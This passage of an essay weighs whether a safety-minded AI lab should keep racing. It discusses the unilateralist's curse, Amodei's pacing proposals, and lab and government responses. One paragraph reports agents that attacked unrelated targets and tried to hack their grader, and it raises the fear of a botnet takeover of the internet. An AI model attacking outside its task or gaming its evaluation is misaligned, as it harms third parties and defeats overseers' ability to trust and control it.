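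Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not accuse his colleagues of faking their concern. Huamani reports that two current employees publicly agreed with him. They can argue that a warning from inside the company is harder to dismiss, but they also continue to use their skills to help the company.

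His resignation illustrates Glover's point about principled refusal. Anthropic can hire another researcher, but a replacement would not have written the post, which reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Most resignations attract no such attention, and this one may not change any law. In the online debate, a researcher who had stopped working on capabilities about ten years earlier admitted that the effect of stopping was very hard to estimate.

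### What if every lab reasons this way?

According to Coxon, as reported in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's staff understand the danger but keep going because they believe that no rival will act as responsibly, and that they therefore have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. OpenAI's founders had said much the same about Google. At most one lab can be the most careful, so if five labs each believe they are, at least four are wrong.

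Suppose one developer is already at work and every developer's true risk is 25%. Each newcomer believes that its own risk is 15%, that everyone else's is 30%, and that all developers are equally likely to build the decisive system. Each newcomer also knows that every arrival raises everyone's risk by a tenth.

| Newcomer | Risk it expects if it stays out | Risk it expects if it joins | True risk if it joins |
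|---|---|---|---|
| Second developer | 30% | 24.8% | 27.5% |
| Third | 33% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Fourth | 36.3% | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| Fifth | 39.9% | 39.5% | 36.6% |
| Sixth | 43.9% | 44.3% | (stays out) |

Four newcomers join, each convinced that it is reducing the danger, and together they raise the true risk from 25% to 36.6%. Their only mistake is in how they rank themselves. Each does the arithmetic correctly and accounts for the speed-up.

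This is some reason to ask the question that Glover dismissed. Only one lab can be the most careful, but several may believe they are, and labs can act only on what they believe. The useful question is therefore what happens if every lab that believes itself the most careful joins. A lab's sincere confidence in its own care is poor evidence that it is the most careful, and it needs evidence that its rivals could not equally cite for themselves. A particular lab may still be right to join, because the others may carry on whatever it does.

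Glover worried about many people adopting his kind of reasoning, since most people don't think subtly and tend to favour themselves. He answered that a moral view can consistently require its holders to act on it in secret. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, sums this up as "keep it a secret". Anthropic can't keep its argument secret because it has already published it, and any new competitor can borrow it.

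### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions don't prevent this kind of error. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects them all. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, even if the average estimate is accurate.

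Suppose several labs could each release a new capability whose true value to the world is −1, and their estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. With *n* labs, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is 29% for two labs, 50% for four and 82% for ten.

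Labs can correct for this without talking to each other by requiring a higher estimate of a step's value before they act. If good and bad steps are equally common and their values vary about as much as the errors in the labs' estimates, the best threshold for four labs is about 1. The chance that at least one of the four takes the harmful step then falls from 50% to 9%. Little is lost by raising the threshold, because if the true value were +1, at least one lab would still act 94% of the time.

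*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* analyses the problem with game theory. A lab's choice affects the outcome only if all the others hold back, so it should consider what it can infer about the step from their restraint. But if every lab reasoned this way and held back, their restraint would not be evidence about the step, so in equilibrium they act some of the time. With fifteen actors who each judge correctly 75% of the time, someone takes a harmful step 99% of the time if they all trust their own judgement, and about 43% of the time if they reason strategically. A majority vote is wrong less than 2% of the time.

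Who should vote is a harder question. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to take it. A poll of frontier AI labs would likewise leave out researchers who refused to build frontier models, as well as the billions of people the result would affect.

The model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. A careful lab that joins an existing race denies this, so the model fits that decision less well than a decision to be first with a new capability or to publish a powerful method. The model also helps explain which labs exist, since groups that overestimate their own carefulness are the most likely to found one.

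Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that progress has often depended on people who defied their peers. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. Coxon also acted alone. A wider vote might have supported both men, but the objection is a reason not to treat agreement among insiders as decisive either way.

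### Money, status and the lab's own estimate

The curse describes errors that are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but money pushes a lab's errors toward optimism. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the people who estimate its risks would lose a lot of money by concluding that it should stop. Their standing also depends on the belief that their work is helping.

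Nobody has measured how much this distorts a lab's judgement, but an invented example shows how much an outsider might still trust the lab's claim to be safer. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that the lab's true risk is 15% or the same 30% as its rivals'. Suppose also that a safer lab would claim to be safer 95% of the time, and that a lab that is no safer but has a fortune at stake would make the same claim 80% of the time, often sincerely. Hearing the claim then raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that the lab is safer from 50% to only 54%. The lab's expected risk is about 22%, and the argument holds only if the speed-up is no more than 10%, half the original limit.

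Small distortions in a lab's favour also add up. A lab might estimate its own risk at 15%, its rivals' at 30% and the speed-up at 10%, and conclude that taking part cuts the total risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the true figures are 18%, 27% and 12%, the benefit falls to about a tenth of a percentage point.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested. That is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he is right about the risk. Critics can also gain attention and status from their views, and some compete with the companies they criticize. Testing by outsiders who have full access and own no shares in the company is more useful than knowing whether either side is sincere.

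### Are clean hands overrated?

Refusing can be self-serving too. Glover quotes Solzhenitsyn's line that an honest man may let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thought that people who follow this principle may preserve their own moral purity while others suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel starts to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

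We often admire people who refuse on principle, but Glover warned that this doesn't mean they acted rightly. If Jim cannot bring himself to shoot, he shows an admirable trait that has too much influence over him. If he lets nineteen more people die because he has read Williams on integrity, he is putting himself first, like the woman with the onion.

A lab that withdrew would face a version of this problem. Its staff might feel relieved, but if a rival then released a dangerous model without the filters the staff would have used, they would bear some responsibility for having left. They probably wouldn't find out how much difference leaving had made, so they could easily keep believing they had chosen well.

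Williams replied that people who call George's revulsion self-indulgent squeamishness are asking him to treat it as an unpleasant feeling, when to him it expresses a judgement that the work is wrong. The charge has even less force against the objection about consent, which rests on the claims of the people at risk and would stand even if nobody at the lab cared about their own moral purity.

### When should a sincere believer stop?

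The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a useful model because he worked on the atomic bomb out of concern about a rival and left when he changed his mind about the threat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful explosion, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in other scientists and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, triggered Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

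A lab that sincerely holds the argument should be able to name findings that would have the same effect:

- Independent tests show, over several generations of models, that its customers would otherwise use something about as safe. Displacing rivals then achieves nothing, and the lab needs another reason to release.
- It is about to reach a dangerous capability well before anyone else. It can't say that someone else would do it anyway about the months by which it leads, so it should at least use them to wait.
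- After several years, rivals still ignore its most important precautions and its political influence has produced little. It should then stop counting future influence as a benefit.
- It can't persuade well-informed outsiders that it could control its next model. Its own risk may then be close to its rivals', and it should stop building more capable models.

People with no financial stake in the company should judge whether any of these has happened, and the lab should publish the tests before it knows the results. Even if Karnofsky is right to distrust binding promises to pause, a lab could at least promise to explain publicly why it is going ahead whenever the outside judges find that one of its conditions has been met.

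## Does the answer change if developers can slow down together?

The case for releasing compares what happens if one lab takes part with what happens if it doesn't, assuming everyone else keeps racing. Its first premise is that powerful AI is coming whatever any single lab does. That can be true even if the leading labs could delay powerful AI by years by slowing down together. If they could, a lab also has to consider whether its presence at the frontier makes a joint slowdown more or less likely.

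The lab's effect on the chance of a joint slowdown can matter more than its own safety. Suppose the careful lab's presence raises everyone's risk by a tenth, so that in the earlier illustration the risk is 27.5% if it takes part and 30% if it stays out. Suppose also that a joint slowdown has a 40% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10% in either case. The expected risk is then 20.5% with the lab and 22% without it. If the lab's presence lowers the chance of a slowdown to 30%, the expected risk with the lab rises to about 22.3%, and staying out is safer. If its presence raises the chance to 50%, the expected risk falls to about 18.8%. Joint action also worked better in Gan's model, where one lab slowing almost to a halt achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule did.

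### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the company's approach until then as a middle way between not building AI and building it recklessly. The idea was that Anthropic would show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and others would start competing on safety. He now thought that investing in safety was not enough, because capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up.

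Two developments had convinced Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

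Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In March 2023, computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because those models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and researchers could have learned little from them about such dangers. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

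In 2023 Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models for safety research because the most serious dangers might appear only in very capable systems. If current models already show those dangers, safety researchers need more time with them and have less need for the next model.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
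2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step bound Anthropic, which committed to it regardless of what others did. That step made the company easier to inspect but did not slow it down. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

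### How rivals responded

Rivals quickly endorsed the idea. Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The four biggest labs took nine hours in all to back a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

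Public agreement is weak evidence that a developer will slow down. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, and he founded xAI the same year. OpenAI's actions are better evidence. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told employees the company was considering slowing down, and that it had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. By late September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Its representatives also said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). But OpenAI delayed Astra before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused that delay.

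The US government was much less receptive. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### What Anthropic proposed and did in November

On 30 November, Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier and describes voluntary first steps towards them. The table matches each principle with the closest thing Anthropic has done.

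| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Reviews by METR, which cannot block anything |
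| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company, on the model of bank supervisors | Evaluators have begun work |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Training of the next model delayed from November to at least January |

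Separately from the training delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. The company also moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments and does not promise to make them permanent.

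The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. It ranges from using AI to write routine code, which companies have done for years, to a model building its successor without any human understanding how, which he thinks no company should attempt. During Anthropic's 14-day period, staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable.

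The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how little time this adds. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because the company can keep improving its methods with older models while it waits.

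On the same assumption, the legal version would add 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei says safety researchers need. Anthropic has therefore adopted between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure. By the earlier estimate, a delay that slightly weakens the lab's position is worthwhile only if it postpones the decisive system by more than about two and a half months. Häggström's 84 days is slightly longer than that, but the decisive system would be postponed by the full 84 days only if rivals waited too.

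Amodei restated Anthropic's original argument more directly than the company had before, writing that if it built carefully, it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. He described one way this works through hiring. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

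Those concessions matter for releases because, if a lab can influence others from second place, it needs a smaller lead than Anthropic has sought. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company's approach draws rivals into two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to a "top" that he considers woefully inadequate.

### What governments have agreed

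On 29 September, executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia met Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord has four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The White House said it might later give the accord legal force.

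The accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei notes that the accord encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators. It therefore makes some progress on his first step, which would help outsiders verify a slowdown, but none on the slowdown itself.

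Talks between the United States and China have also produced more on communication than on the pace of AI development. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), did not find that promise in any written statement from the talks.

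A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't let either side see how fast the other is training new models.

American politics may now favour legislation more than it did in September. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift after the midterm elections. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but he had found Anthropic's leaked October draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's lobbying on the next bill will show whether it holds Amodei's position or the draft's.

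### Rules written by the winner

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a media scholar who studies technology executives' manifestos, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked others to slow down. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The company already had the testing and auditing practices that the government would impose on its competitors under the plan, and it could revise its own promises if they got in its way. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the labs appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as its use in killing people in war.

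Whether a speed limit would protect Anthropic's lead depends on which models the limit covers. Suppose a leader finishes a model two months before its rival finishes an equally good one. If each must wait 90 days before using its model for research, the leader stays two months ahead. If the wait applies only to a model significantly better than any that already exists, the rival's model is exempt, and the rival can start using it a month before the leader can use its own. Amodei's wording, "significantly greater capabilities", doesn't settle which rule he means.

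Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more serious. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Evaluators at an AI company would sit beside people who earn several times as much, and many would end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

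METR has since published criticisms of Anthropic's risk report, which a captured evaluator probably would not have done. This partly answers Karpf's objection, but Anthropic could have refused METR access. Its November proposal to give testers the legal power to block training would address much of the objection if Congress passed it.

### Developers outside the agreement

A slowdown among American companies would not bind Chinese developers or anyone who already has open weights. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and the leaders would lose the margin that lets them take precautions.

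The size of the lead limits how much time a slowdown can gain. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose it is six months, and American labs halve their speed while Chinese labs keep theirs. The Chinese labs catch up after a year, by which time the American labs have made six months' worth of progress instead of twelve. The slowdown has therefore delayed the frontier by six months, the length of the lead. A larger or smaller slowdown would change how soon the Chinese labs catch up, but not the total delay.

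The calculation changes if Chinese labs depend on American ones. If losing some of the American models they learn from slows them by a quarter, they take two years to catch up, and the slowdown gains a full year. tilmanr and Schaeffer pointed out that today's measured lag does not show how large this effect would be. Restrictions on distillation and chip exports could lengthen the lead, and Amodei supports tighter export controls. But China has less reason to join a slowdown if it thinks the United States is using one to keep it behind.

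Open-weight developers might also slow down somewhat without signing an agreement. Moonshot has a rule of staying behind closed models in hacking skill, so if those models improved more slowly, it would have to wait longer to release its own, though nothing requires the company to keep that rule.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to leaving these developers out for a different reason. He sympathises with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere. He believes that AI thinkers around San Francisco increasingly make plans for a small coalition, when they should follow principles that would make the world better if everyone followed them. An agreement that lets a few American companies decide when everyone else may advance fails that test, even if it makes AI safer.

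### Would it be legal, and could anyone check?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to hold back better products could well count as such an agreement. Good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, and rejected their defence that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would remove most of the antitrust problem. A company can also slow down by itself and publicly invite others to follow, since that involves no agreement.

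Outsiders could verify some promises more easily than others. Pre-training occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, so an evaluator with access to a company's computing records could probably confirm that a large run had not started. The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic may still use the new model for safety work. Some safety work also makes models more capable, as RLHF did, so an evaluator would have to judge the purpose of each project.

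A speed limit also requires an agreed measure of how much better a new model is. Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing one based on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. But a company might keep its model's perplexity above the legal threshold while improving the model in other ways.

Verification between countries would be harder still, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading labs. A hidden research programme would matter most in the situation Fudenberg and Koh studied, where firms hold back only if they can soon see whether a rival has stopped doing so.

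### Did Anthropic's position help or hurt?

On a favourable reading, Anthropic earned a place at the frontier and then used it to bring the other developers towards a slowdown. Altman and Musk had a reason to answer Amodei that they would not have had if he ran a small research institute. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

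But the pressure for a slowdown also came from sources other than a frontier lab's chief executive. Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn wide attention days before the September essay. He had worked at Anthropic, which probably made people listen to him, but he had his greatest influence by leaving. Amodei's second reason for changing his mind was an attack by OpenAI's agents, which would have alarmed the public even if Anthropic had not existed.

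The less favourable reading is that Anthropic helped create the race it now wants to slow. OpenAI set off much of that race with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, some of it before Anthropic had anything to sell, but Anthropic bears more responsibility for the recent acceleration. Amodei's first reason for pacing is that AI now speeds up AI research, and METR found Anthropic's own models improving about twice as fast as before. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that a company that takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to.

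Both readings can be true, because a company can help cause a race and still be well placed to end it. The favourable reading needs evidence that rivals have slowed down because of Anthropic. OpenAI's pause in training is the best candidate, but OpenAI may have paused because of its own security incidents. No measurement yet shows that the field has slowed.

Critics and defenders also disagree about what Anthropic should do while it waits for an agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes what he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail, so he wants careful labs to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe at the critical moment. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining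 the AI Race*, Alexander says his second choice after a global pause is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

Buterin answers that labs following this plan would behave almost exactly like labs that simply want to win, at least until the final pause. Outsiders therefore cannot tell the two apart, so rivals would find it harder to trust an offer to stop. The plan also requires a lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month.

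A third option is a reversible pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one lab stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the other labs do not follow. The lab could keep earning revenue from its existing models during the pause. Irving admits that deciding whether others have followed would mean acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do well. Karnofsky would add that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

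A pause could be worth trying even if it has only a small chance of leading to a joint slowdown. Suppose a failed pause cuts the lab's chance of building the decisive system from about 33% to 30%, raising the overall risk from 25% to 25.5%, while a successful one leads to a joint slowdown with a risk of 10%. If no slowdown would happen otherwise, the pause is worth trying when its chance of success is above about 3%. If failure would cut the lab's chance to 20%, that threshold rises to about 12%. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small version of such a pause, though Amodei did not make its length depend on what rivals do.
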